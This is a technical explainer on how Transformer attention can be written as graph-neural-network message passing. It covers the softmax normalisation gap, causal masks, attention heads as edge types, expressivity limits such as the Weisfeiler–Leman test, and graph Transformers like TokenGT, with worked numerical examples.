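# Transformers as graph neural networks: attention as message passing, and what it explains about multi-step reasoning

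## Graphs, message passing and the Transformer layer

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text, by updating each element with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly every large language model now uses some version of it. A graph neural network (GNN) processes data made up of things and the connections between them, such as atoms and bonds or papers and citations. It updates its description of each thing using the descriptions of the things connected to it.

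Attention, the central operation of a Transformer, is a special case of message passing, the central operation of most graph neural networks (GNNs), although the two architectures have different origins. In a GNN, information travels along the edges of a graph, one step per layer. This picture could help explain how a Transformer gets from "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" to "A leads to C". Whether it applies to Transformers depends a lot on which graph one means, and there are at least three candidates.

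### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a directed graph, each edge runs from a sender to a receiver, and a node's neighbours are the senders whose edges run into it. The adjacency matrix records the edges in a square table with one row and one column per node. The entry in row *i*, column *j* is 1 if node *i* receives an edge from node *j*, and 0 otherwise. (Some texts swap rows and columns.) In a weighted graph, the entries can be other numbers that give the strength of each edge.

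Take three nodes A, B and C, with one edge from A to B and one from B to C. The adjacency matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by itself gives a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in row C, column A, because exactly one two-edge route leads from A to C. A step along one edge is called a hop, and the *k*-th power of an adjacency matrix gives the number of *k*-hop routes between every pair of nodes.

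Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave message passing its usual form. Each node *i* carries a vector $h_i$, its state. One round of message passing replaces every state at once:

$$m_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)} M(h_i,h_j,e_{ij}),\qquad h_i^{\text{new}}=U(h_i,m_i)$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node *i*. The message function $M$ computes a message for each incoming edge from the receiver's state, the sender's state and any edge data $e_{ij}$, such as the type of a chemical bond. The node adds up its messages, and the update function $U$ combines the sum with the node's old state. All nodes share the learned parameters of $M$ and $U$, so the same network can run on a graph of five nodes or five thousand. A mean or maximum can replace the sum, but the result must not depend on the order of the messages, because a node's neighbours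 have no natural order.

In message passing, information travels at most one hop per round. Suppose four nodes form a chain, A to B to C to D, and each node's state is a list of names that starts with only its own. In each round, every node sends a copy of its list to the next node, which merges it into its own. After one round D's list contains C and D. After two it also contains B, because C received B's name in the first round. A's name reaches D only in the third round. The same limit holds for any graph. If every state after *m* rounds depends only on nodes at most *m* hops away, then one more round brings in the neighbours' states and extends the limit by one hop. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) states the rule in this form and adds that it fails if the network also keeps a global state that all nodes can read.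 The rule gives only an upper limit on what could have reached a node after *L* rounds, since a real state is a vector of fixed size and may have lost most of that information.

### Inside a Transformer layer

Text enters a Transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, 512 numbers long in the original design and up to tens of thousands in large models. Then it passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network.

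Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update token *i*, the head scores each token *j* by taking the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key. It divides the scores by a constant and applies the softmax function, which converts them into positive attention weights that add up to 1. For instance, softmax converts 1 and 0 into about 0.73 and 0.27. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight.

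*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that this computation has two separable parts. Queries and keys determine which tokens information moves from, and values determine what information moves.

A weighted average blurs together the vectors it combines, a drawback that Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged. To counter it, they used several attention heads, eight in the original model, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights. In the usual description, the layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding each head's contribution separately.

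The heads add their output to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. Information that one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

The feed-forward network, or MLP, comes after attention. It expands a token's vector (from 512 to 2,048 numbers in the original Transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and shrinks the result back to its original size. With those sizes, it accounts for about two thirds of the parameters in an encoder layer. It processes each token separately, so attention is the only part of the architecture that moves information between tokens. Layers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors to keep training stable.

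Attention as described so far does not take token order into account, so "A leads to B" and "B leads to A" would produce the same four vectors, only shuffled. Transformers therefore add information about position, originally by adding a positional encoding, a vector computed from the token's place in the sequence, to each token's vector at the start. Language models also need a causal mask. They learn to predict the next token, so during training no token may receive information from the tokens that follow it. The mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero, and the weights of the token itself and those before it sum to one.

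A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces a probability for each possible next token, and the program running the model picks one.

### Three graphs in one prompt

The prompt "A leads to B, B leads to C" has nine tokens if each word and the comma count as one token each. The example involves three different graphs.

| | Nodes | Edges | Source of the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token graph | nine tokens | 45, each from a token to itself or to a later one | the architecture and its mask |
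| Attention graph | the same nine tokens | the same 45, each with a weight between 0 and 1 | the trained model and this input, separately for every head and layer |
| Problem graph | A, B and C | two: A to B, B to C | the facts in the prompt |

The token graph holds no information about a prompt's content, so all nine-token prompts have the same one. In a Transformer without a mask, the adjacency matrix is all ones in every layer, and any locality has to come from a second matrix of edge weights that the model computes from the input (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2024, *Elucidating Graph Neural Networks, Transformers, and Graph Transformers*). This second matrix is the attention graph. A model with six layers of eight heads computes 48 attention graphs for each prompt.

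Researchers use "attention graph" to mean different things. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) starts from one directed, weighted graph per head and layer, then merges the heads. *HalluZig* (2026) averages the heads of each layer and keeps only the strongest edges. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (2025) uses the term for a single graph of the whole network, made by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. This product is the weighted counterpart of taking powers of an adjacency matrix. It includes only the attention weights, so it leaves out whatever the MLPs do to the information. Many authors draw the arrows from the attending token to the token it attends to, which is opposite to the way information moves, so the direction is worth checking in each diagram.

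The problem graph is the one a person would sketch on paper, and it isn't built into any part of the model. Battaglia and colleagues distinguish data with explicit relations, such as road networks, from data whose relations one must infer or assume, such as text. The simplest assumption for text is that every word is connected to every other, as in the Transformer.

The problem graph and the token graph differ even in this nine-token example. The problem graph has one node for B, but the token graph has two, the fourth and sixth tokens, and nothing in the architecture marks them as both standing for B. C is two hops from A in the problem graph but only one in the token graph, because the last token can attend directly to the first. Since a single layer lets each token attend to every earlier one, the rule that *L* rounds cover at most *L* hops puts no useful limit on how far information can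 travel in a Transformer. If depth matters for chaining "A leads to B" with "B leads to C", it must be for some other reason.

### What counts as multi-step reasoning

The reason lies in dependence. Multi-step reasoning means answering a question in which one step needs the result of another. Suppose someone asks where A leads and also where B leads. That takes two lookups, but they can happen in either order or at the same time, and no reasoning in several steps is necessary. Now suppose the question is where one arrives after two steps from A. The second lookup cannot begin until the first has produced B. (A correct answer proves little in so small a case, because a model that merely repeated the last letter would also answer C.)

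Battaglia and colleagues define relational reasoning more broadly, as manipulating entities and relations using rules for composing them. Multi-step reasoning in the narrower sense also requires the steps to occur in sequence.

A Transformer can meet that requirement in two ways, the first of which is within a single forward pass. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so none can use what another has just found. An earlier layer has to write a representation of B into the residual stream, and a later layer has to use it. The smallest well-understood example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models without MLPs. If the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. To find the right place, the head needs each token's vector to include information about the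 previous token, which a head in an earlier layer must supply. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

The other way is through written text. A model can output "A leads to B" as an intermediate line, and those words become input tokens for the next forward pass, where every later token can attend to them. This intermediate reasoning is called a chain of thought. In graph terms, it adds new nodes to the token graph while the model is working.

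### How the comparison arose

GNNs are older than Transformers. Gori and colleagues described them in 2005 and Scarselli and colleagues in 2009, and these early versions repeated the update until the states settled. In 2017, Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight published models fitted their message-passing scheme with a fixed number of rounds. They used the scheme to predict 13 quantum-mechanical properties of small molecules and reached the accuracy that chemists ask for on 11 of them.

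Vaswani and colleagues published the Transformer two months later without mentioning graphs. The link came from GNN research that autumn, in *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018. Inspired by self-attention, they used it to let each node weight its neighbours unequally. They noted that the most general form of their mechanism would let every node attend to every other, "dropping all structural information". To restore the structure, they masked attention so that a paper in a citation network could attend only to itself and to papers linked to it by a citation. The causal mask works the same way, but follows the order of the text instead of a given graph.

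In 2018, Battaglia and colleagues put both kinds of model into one framework. They described a sentence as a fully connected graph of words and suggested interpreting each attention head as a different type of edge. Gilmer and Vaswani were both among the paper's 27 authors. In 2020, *My Body is a Cage*, a paper on control problems, mentioned the equivalence in a single sentence of background and credited it to Battaglia and colleagues.

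Chaitanya Joshi's 2020 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, did much to popularize the idea. Joshi credited earlier work, including a talk by Arthur Szlam, but was unsure whether the important edges of a sentence could be recovered from a trained model's attention, writing, "I'm not so convinced by this view yet."

Five years later, Joshi (2025), in a paper also called *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, set out the equations side by side and added an explanation for the Transformer's success. Current chips are well suited to dense matrix multiplication but not to passing messages along the edges of a sparse graph, so typical GNNs train orders of magnitude more slowly. Joshi describes Transformers as GNNs "currently winning the hardware lottery". *Graph Variate Neural Networks* (2025) took this as a reason to build better GNNs using ideas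 from Transformers.

Sáez de Ocáriz Borde had meanwhile raised two cautions. The first is that Transformers are often inaccurately described as graph attention networks on a full graph. Both pass messages with attention, but they compute the weights by different formulas. The second is that it is a matter of semantics whether to call the process "message passing" when no graph structure is given.

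The most formal statement so far is a theorem in *X-LogSMask* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that a standard Transformer encoder layer performs one step of message passing on the complete graph, in which every node is a neighbour of every node. The encoder of the 2017 architecture has no causal mask. Most current language models descend from the decoder, which has one, so their token graph is not complete. The first token's only neighbour is itself, and only the last token has every token as a neighbour.

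## One attention layer written as one round of message passing

The algebra behind that theorem is short, but the usual version has a gap at the softmax. The softmax produces the weights of the attention graph, so the gap affects how one should interpret those weights.

### Matching the formulas

Write $h_i$ for the vector at token *i*. For a single attention head, $s_{ij}$ is the score that token *i* gives sender *j*, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $z_i$ is the head's output:

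$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt d},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(s_{ik})},\qquad z_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\alpha_{ij}\,W_V h_j$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the query, key and value, and *d* is the number of entries in a query. $N(i)$ contains the tokens that token *i* may attend to. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores small. Vaswani and colleagues noted that the dot product of two random vectors has variance *d* if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their queries had 64 entries, so without the division, scores would typically be about 8 in size, and the softmax would give nearly all the weight to one token.

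Message passing needs a message function *M*, a sum over the neighbours, and an update function *U* that combines the sum with the node's old state. If the message from *j* to *i* is $\alpha_{ij}W_V h_j$, then the summed message is $z_i$. Everything that remains in the layer belongs to the update. In the original Transformer it consists of two steps:

$$h_i'=\mathrm{LN}(h_i+W_O z_i),\qquad h_i^{\text{new}}=\mathrm{LN}\big(h_i'+\mathrm{MLP}(h_i')\big)$$

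Here LN is layer normalisation and $W_O$ is the output matrix, which maps the head's result back to the size of the token's vector. The right-hand sides depend only on $h_i$ and $z_i$, the two inputs that *U* may use. The MLP fits this form because it processes each token separately. *Relational Attention* (2022) divides the layer in the same way, grouping the linear layers, normalisation and residual connections into one local update function that all nodes share.

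Published versions of the layer differ slightly. Joshi shortens the update to $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h_i+z_i))$, which leaves out the second residual connection. Many newer models normalise the vectors before attention instead of after it. This is still message passing, because the normalised $h_j$ depends only on $h_j$ and can be computed inside the message function. Each Transformer layer has its own parameters, which also fits the framework because Gilmer and colleagues allowed *M* and *U* to differ from round to round.

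*Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023), a short survey, sorts GNN layers by how much the receiver can influence a message. In a convolutional layer, the sender's transformed state is multiplied by a fixed number. In an attentional layer, the network computes that number from the sender's and receiver's states. In a general message-passing layer, it computes the whole message vector from both states. Transformers are attentional because the value vector $W_V h_j$ is the same for every receiver, and the receiver affects only the weight on that vector. This limits what one head can do but saves a lot of memory, since the layer stores one number per edge, while a general message-passing layer would store a vector.

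### Three tokens by hand

Suppose a sequence has three tokens with the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so each token's query, key and value equal its own vector. We omit the division by $\sqrt d$ and keep the causal mask.

Token 3 may attend to all three tokens. Its scores are the dot products of (1,1) with each vector, which are 1, 1 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.718, 2.718 and 7.389, which sum to 12.826. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576. Token 3 receives the messages (0.212, 0), (0, 0.212) and (0.576, 0.576), which add up to (0.788, 0.788).

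Token 2 can attend to token 1 and itself, with scores 0 and 1. The weights are 0.269 and 0.731, so it receives (0.269, 0.731). Token 1 can attend only to itself, so the weight is 1 and it receives (1, 0).

Written as a matrix, with one row per receiver and one column per sender, the weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.269&0.731&0\\0.212&0.212&0.576\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the matrix of value vectors gives all three results at once, which is how the chips compute them. *Centered Self-Attention Layers* (2023) treats the attention matrix as a normalised adjacency matrix, which determines which nodes exchange information. "Normalised" here means that each row adds up to 1. Convolutional GNNs also use normalised adjacency matrices, but their entries usually depend only on the graph's structure, not on what the nodes contain. In a well-known version that Gilmer and colleagues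 discuss, the weight of an edge is one divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' neighbour counts.

The diagonal entries are self-loops, edges from a token to itself. The residual connection then adds the old state, which takes token 3 to (1.788, 1.788) before normalisation and the MLP. In the first component, 1 comes from the residual connection, 0.576 from the self-loop and 0.212 from token 1. A token's own information therefore reaches its next state through both the self-loop and the residual connection, and the softmax does not affect the residual connection.

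### The gap and its repair

Now change token 1 from (1,0) to (2,0) and leave tokens 2 and 3 exactly as they were. Token 3's scores become 2, 1 and 2, and its weights change as follows:

| Sender | Weight when token 1 is (1,0) | Weight when token 1 is (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.212 | 0.422 |
| Token 2 | 0.212 | 0.155 |
| Token 3 | 0.576 | 0.422 |

The message from token 2 to token 3 has shrunk from (0, 0.212) to (0, 0.155), although neither token changed. By definition, a message in message passing may depend only on its sender, its receiver and the edge between them. The softmax violates this because its denominator sums the exponentials for all the tokens in $N(i)$.

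The usual proof defines the message function as a function of two states, then gives it a formula whose denominator runs over the whole sentence. Joshi does this, and so do Li and colleagues in the proof of their theorem. Dussolle and Liò (2025) admit in an appendix to *How Smoothing is N-simplicial Attention?* that the pairwise formula is "not completely rigorous" because of the normalisation. They add that all messages into one node share the same denominator, so one could move the division into the aggregation step. This solves the problem, but the aggregation is then no longer a plain sum.

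One can also keep the plain sum and move the division into the update. Let each sender transmit a pair, consisting of the exponential of the score and the value vector multiplied by that exponential:

$$M(h_i,h_j)=\big(e^{s_{ij}},\;e^{s_{ij}}\,W_V h_j\big)$$

The receiver adds up the first parts to get a total $a_i$ and the second parts to get a vector $b_i$. The update function first computes $z_i=b_i/a_i$, then continues as before.

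In the original example, token 1 sends token 3 the pair 2.718 and (2.718, 0). Token 2 sends 2.718 and (0, 2.718), and token 3 sends itself 7.389 and (7.389, 7.389). The totals are 12.826 and (10.107, 10.107), and dividing gives the correct result, (0.788, 0.788). When token 1 changes to (2,0), its pair becomes 7.389 and (14.778, 0), while the other two pairs stay the same. The totals become 17.496 and (22.167, 10.107), and dividing gives (1.267, 0.578), which matches ordinary attention. Each message now depends on only two tokens, and the equivalence is exact. Running a Transformer this way would be impractical, if only because the exponential of 89 is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

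Gilmer and colleagues' definition allows this division, because *U* can be any learned differentiable function. The denominator is never zero, since exponentials are positive and every token receives at least its own message. But in many working GNNs *U* is a small MLP, which can only approximate a division. *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer* (Cai, Hy and colleagues, 2023) addresses this while proving a related result. It assumes that the states and matrices stay within fixed bounds, which keeps the denominator above some positive minimum, and shows that an MLP can then approximate the division as closely as desired.

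Their case was linear attention, a cheaper variant that replaces $\exp(q\cdot k)$ with a product $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where the function $\phi$ transforms the query and the key separately. The query's factor can then move outside both sums. What stays inside is the same for every receiver, so a single additional node with a connection to all the others can collect both totals in one round and send them back in the next. For *n* tokens this takes 2*n* edges, against $n^2$ for the complete graph. The softmax's exponential doesn't split up so conveniently, and each receiver needs totals of its own. (A causal mask has the same effect even in linear attention, because each position then sums over a different set of senders.)

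The repair doesn't work for some forms of attention. Dussolle and Liò propose one that scores a receiver against a group of senders jointly, for instance with a triple product of one query and two keys, and forms one message from the whole group. They conclude that message passing between pairs can't describe it.

The gap doesn't affect the claim that a Transformer layer performs one round of message passing. It matters more when the weights in an attention graph are read as strengths of relations. An attention weight is a share of a fixed total, so it can fall because another token's score has risen, even if the two tokens it connects fit each other as well as before. Only the ratios between weights avoid this problem. In the example, token 2's weight is about 0.37 times token 3's both before and after the change, because that ratio depends only on the difference between their scores.

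### Heads as kinds of edge, masks as missing edges

Each attention head is a separate kind of edge in the graph. Suppose a second head in the three-token example has a query matrix that swaps the two entries of a vector. Token 2's query becomes (1,0), and its weights become 0.731 for token 1 and 0.269 for itself. Token 1 now has two parallel edges to token 2, with weight 0.269 in the original head and 0.731 in the second. These edges can also carry different content, since each head has its own value matrix.

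GNNs used different types of edge before Transformers existed. Gilmer and colleagues describe gated graph neural networks, published in 2016, in which every edge has a label, such as the type of a chemical bond. The model learns one matrix per label and computes each message by multiplying the sender's state by the matrix for that edge's label. The label comes with the data and determines which matrix the network uses for a given pair, whereas in a Transformer every head connects every permitted pair, and any specialisation among heads comes from training.

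Each head has its own softmax, so the repaired message must contain one pair per head. The original Transformer has eight heads and 64-number values, so each message contains 8 × 65 = 520 numbers. The update function divides each head's vector by that head's total, joins the results and multiplies them by the output matrix.

The causal mask removes edges. It gives each later token a score of minus infinity, so the repaired message from that token is the number 0 and a vector of zeros. These add nothing to either total, just as if there were no edge. Among three tokens, the mask removes three of the nine possible edges. The graph is now directed, and information moves only from left to right, which affects what a model retains from different parts of its input. A new token at the end therefore adds a node and the edges into it without changing the older nodes.

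The mask has to act before the softmax. If we computed token 2's weights over all three tokens, we would get 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422, and deleting the forbidden third weight afterwards would leave a sum of 0.577 instead of 1. Worse, the two remaining weights would still depend on token 3 through the softmax's denominator, so information about a later token would leak backwards.

The translation encoder-decoder that Vaswani and colleagues built has another pattern, in which queries come from the output sentence and keys and values come from the input sentence, so all the edges run from input tokens to output tokens. Vaswani and colleagues also considered restricting attention to a neighbourhood of *r* positions around each token to save computation on long texts, and noted that the longest path between two tokens would then grow in proportion to *n/r*. This restriction brings back the hop limit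 of GNNs, because distant tokens need several layers to exchange information.

A mask can also scale an edge's weight up or down. Adding the logarithm of a number *g* to a score multiplies its exponential by *g*, so the causal mask is the special case in which *g* is 1 for permitted edges and 0 for forbidden ones. Li and colleagues use this to put a given graph into a Transformer. They take a normalised adjacency matrix and add the logarithm of its entries to the scores. Different heads get different powers of the matrix, so one head favours direct neighbours, the next favours nodes two hops away, and so on. Their models achieved the best results on 13 of 20 graph benchmarks. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they add a tiny constant, for example $10^{-30}$, and they add the mask to the score before dividing by $\sqrt d$. If *d* were 64, a missing edge would keep a factor of about 0.0002,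 so the mask would strongly suppress the edge without removing it completely.

With heads and masks included, the full match looks like this:

| Message passing | One Transformer layer |
|---|---|
| Node and its state | Token position and its vector in the residual stream |
| Neighbours of a node | The tokens that the mask allows it to attend to, itself included |
| Kind of edge | Attention head |
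| Message | For each head, exp(score) and exp(score) times the value vector |
| Aggregation | Plain sums of both parts |
| Update | Division, output matrix, residual connections, normalisation, MLP |

### Attention over given neighbours

A given graph can also replace the causal mask. Suppose its edges form a chain from token 1 to token 2 to token 3, and each token has a self-loop. Token 3 then attends only to token 2 and itself, with scores 1 and 2 and weights 0.269 and 0.731, and it receives (0.731, 1). Nothing from token 1 reaches it in this round. Only $N(i)$ has changed. In this sense, Joshi describes Graph Attention Networks (GATs) as Transformers with attention restricted to local neighbourhoods.

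The description fits a general type of layer better than it fits the model that Veličković and colleagues published. In writing out the GAT formula, Joshi uses separate query and key matrices, which the original doesn't have. The original applies a single matrix *W* to all nodes, for scoring and for the messages alike. It has no MLP after attention, and it scores an edge by putting the two transformed states side by side and multiplying them by a learned vector *a*:

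$$s_{ij}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a\cdot[Wh_i \,\|\, Wh_j]\big)$$

The two bars mean concatenation, and LeakyReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones.

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) showed in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that GAT's scoring rule limits each head to ranking the senders in the same order for every receiver, which they call static attention. If *a* is split into two halves, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the expression inside the brackets is $a_1\cdot Wh_i+a_2\cdot Wh_j$. For a given receiver, the first term is the same for all senders, so their order depends only on the second term, which doesn't involve the receiver. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve this order, so the receiver can only make the distribution sharper or flatter.

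In the three-token example without a mask, tokens 1 and 2 each give a dot-product score of 1 to themselves and 0 to each other, so they rank the two tokens in opposite orders. A single GAT head can't reproduce this with any choice of *a* and *W*, because its attention is static.

Brody and colleagues built a test in which this ability is all that counts. Each graph has *k* nodes that hold a letter and a number, and *k* others that hold only a letter and must find the number that goes with it. Every node of the second group has an edge from every node of the first, and the pairing of letters and numbers differs from graph to graph. GATs with one head failed to fit even the training data, for any value of *k*. With eight heads they fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. Brody and colleagues then changed the order of operations, applying the vector *a* after the LeakyReLU instead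 of before it. This version, GATv2, reached 100% on training and test graphs with a single head, even for *k* = 100. (They also prove that Transformer-style dot-product scoring is strictly weaker than GATv2, so the Transformer's formula isn't the most general one either.)

The test is a simplified version of the lookup in multi-step reasoning. When a prompt contains several facts of the form "A leads to B", a token representing B must attend to a different fact than a token representing A, so the attention weights must depend on both ends of the edge.

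### What "learned graph" means

Training a Transformer produces the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for every head in every layer, and these stay the same for all inputs. The model computes new edges for each input and does not keep them afterward, so the common statement that a Transformer learns its own graph does not mean that training produces a list of edges. In the three-token example, changing token 1 changed the graph even though the matrices remained identity matrices.

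The graph also changes from layer to layer. Without normalisation and the MLP, the three states after one layer are (2, 0), (0.269, 1.731) and (1.788, 1.788). If the next layer also had identity matrices, token 3's weights would be 0.053, 0.053 and 0.893, compared with 0.212, 0.212 and 0.576 in the first layer. The weights change even though the matrices and the prompt are the same, because the second layer works on states that the first has already mixed. In a real model the matrices also differ between layers, and tracing information through the whole stack means combining the graphs from all the layers into one.

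In his survey, Veličković considers what a GNN can do when the data come without a graph. If we assume no edges, each node is processed separately. If we assume all edges, the weights must be able to depend on the receiver, because the fixed, uniform weights of a convolutional layer would give every node the same sum. An attentional layer on the complete graph has such weights and is essentially a Transformer. The third option, called latent graph inference, is for the network to choose a definite set of edges and pass messages only along those. This is hard to train because an edge is either in or out, and gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly.

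Attention avoids that difficulty because the softmax gives every permitted edge a weight above zero, however small, instead of selecting some edges. A researcher has to pick a threshold to get a sparser picture with a few strong arrows between tokens.

Other designs keep a lasting graph. *Graph Variate Neural Networks*, for signals such as brain recordings, multiplies two matrices entry by entry. One holds stable connection strengths, typically the correlations between channels over the whole recording, and training can adjust it. The other holds strengths the network recomputes from the signal at each moment. If the stable matrix has a zero for two channels, nothing in the current signal can connect them. In a standard Transformer, the only counterpart to the stable matrix is the mask, which training does not change.

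## What the rewriting proves and what it does not

People who call Transformers graph neural networks may be making any of three claims. The narrowest is that a Transformer layer is an instance of message passing. A stronger one is that Transformers therefore inherit the known powers and limits of GNNs. The strongest is that the graph view is the best way to understand Transformers.

The algebra proves only that attention can be written as message passing. This holds for every Transformer with ordinary pairwise attention, provided the softmax division moves into the update function. The proof doesn't depend on the values of the matrices, so it also holds for a Transformer with random weights. The rewriting alone therefore can't explain why one model reasons well and another doesn't.

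### Limits belong to a graph

The best-known limit on GNNs involves the Weisfeiler–Leman test (1-WL), a 1968 procedure for comparing two graphs. It starts by giving every node the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its current colour and how many of its neighbours have each colour. If the two graphs end up with different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. A GNN whose nodes carry no identifiers can't distinguish two graphs if this test can't, as Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues recall in *Understanding Virtual Nodes* (2024).

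Every atom has two neighbours in a ring of six identical atoms, and also in two separate rings of three. All twelve atoms start with the same state and receive the same messages, so their states are still identical to one another after any number of rounds.

If we give the six atoms to a Transformer as six tokens, without positional encodings, it can't distinguish the two graphs either, because, unlike the GNN, it doesn't receive the bonds. It would also confuse a chain of six atoms with a star, in which one atom is bonded to the other five. A GNN separates those two in one round, because their atoms have different numbers of neighbours. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (Ahvonen, Funk and colleagues, 2025) describes such Transformers as "bags-of-vertices" models.

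The hop limit restricts a GNN on a long chain but not a Transformer, which can connect the two ends in one layer. Both theorems remain true on the complete graph, but there they no longer concern the chain or the molecule, because a proof about a sparse graph relies on its missing edges and the complete graph has none.

In GNN theory, the most expressive ordinary networks add up their messages, so a node can distinguish the neighbours {a, b} from {a, a, b, b}. Attention can't, because it takes an average. In the repaired form of the layer, doubling every token doubles both the sum of the exponentials and the sum of the weighted values, so dividing one by the other gives the same result as before. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (Ma, Pal and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second loss of this kind. GNNs often store counts in the length of a vector, and layer normalisation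 rescales every vector to a standard length.

The causal mask removes edges, so some limits return, but they apply to the masked token graph. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, argues that GNN theory predicts several failures of language models when it accounts for the mask, including over-squashing, the loss of information in vectors of fixed size. This supports a weaker version of the inheritance claim, in which the methods of GNN theory carry over but each result needs a new proof for the graph the Transformer uses.

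### Edges as tokens

*Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) proves that TokenGT, a standard Transformer, is more expressive than all message-passing GNNs of the kind Gilmer and colleagues defined. This seems at first to contradict the narrow claim.

TokenGT receives one token for each node of the input graph and one for each edge. Every node *v* has an identifier $P_v$, and the identifiers are orthogonal unit vectors. The token for node *v* contains its features and $[P_v,P_v]$, and the token for the edge between *u* and *v* contains $[P_u,P_v]$. Another learned vector marks each token as a node or an edge. The dot product of $[P_u,P_v]$ and $[P_k,P_k]$ is 1 if *k* is an end of the edge and 0 otherwise, so an attention head can use it to match edges with their nodes.

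Two layers are enough to separate the ring of six from the two triangles. In the first layer, each node attends equally to the edges that touch it, and each of those edges sends the sum of its two identifiers. A node *u* with neighbours *v* and *w* receives

$$\tfrac12\big[(P_u+P_v)+(P_u+P_w)\big]=P_u+\tfrac12P_v+\tfrac12P_w$$

In the second layer, the token for the edge between *u* and *v* averages what *u* and *v* have collected. If *u*, *v* and *w* form a triangle, *w* is a neighbour of both *u* and *v*, and its identifier arrives with weight ½. In the ring of six, *u* and *v* have no common neighbour, so the identifiers of their other neighbours arrive with weight ¼ each, which an MLP can distinguish from ½.

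The theorem compares TokenGT with GNNs. Both are message-passing networks, but they use different graphs and inputs. The ring has six nodes and six bonds, so a GNN sends twelve messages per round, one in each direction along each bond. TokenGT turns the ring into twelve tokens and sends 144 messages per head and layer, including those from tokens to themselves. Its nodes also have identifiers, which the GNNs in the comparison lack.

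Several earlier papers claimed that their graph Transformers can distinguish more graphs than 1-WL can. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (De Schouwer, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Dong, 2026) traces that power to the positional or structural encodings in the input. The paper studies GraphGPS, a widely used design in which every layer runs a GNN on the given graph alongside attention over all nodes. Without such encodings, GraphGPS can't distinguish more graphs than 1-WL can, despite its global attention. With suitable encodings it can, but so could an expressive GNN with the same encodings.

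Kim and colleagues' experiments agree with this. They trained models to predict a quantum-chemical property on a dataset of 3.7 million molecules:

| Model | Parameters | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on node and edge tokens, no identifiers | 48.5 million | 0.2340 |
| Best GNN without an extra global node | 3.8 million | 0.1195 |
| Best GNN with an extra global node | 6.7 million | 0.1083 |
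| TokenGT, random identifiers | 48.6 million | 0.0962 |
| TokenGT, identifiers computed from the graph | 48.5 million | 0.0910 |
| Best Transformer with built-in graph structure | 48.3 million | 0.0864 |

The identifiers reduced the Transformer's error by more than half, even when they were random and the model had to infer the connections from the edge tokens. Size may explain part of TokenGT's lead over the GNNs, although the only large GNN tested, with 55.2 million parameters, did worse than its small version. In TokenGT's lowest layers, some heads attended mainly to nearby nodes, much like a GNN, while others attended across the whole graph. In the deeper layers, most heads attended globally.

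### One node linked to all others

Attention over all pairs of nodes takes a lot of computation, so GNN researchers often reduce it by using a virtual node, which has an edge to and from every other node. Any two nodes are then at most two hops apart. If a GNN with a virtual node can do everything a graph Transformer can, the complete graph is convenient but adds no expressive power.

A GNN with a virtual node can approximate the linear attention that Cai and colleagues studied, but it needs more rounds of message passing for softmax attention. *Local-to-global Perspectives on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proves that such a GNN can approximate a full attention layer on *n* nodes in a number of rounds that grows in proportion to *n*. Approximating one layer on a text of a thousand tokens would then take about a thousand rounds.

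Southern and colleagues found that the usual virtual node can't give each distant node its own weight, as an attention layer can. It averages all the states and sends the result back, so after two rounds, all nodes more than two hops from a given receiver have influenced it equally. They designed a virtual node that uses the graph to weight nodes unequally, without extra computation. It matched graph Transformers on their benchmarks.

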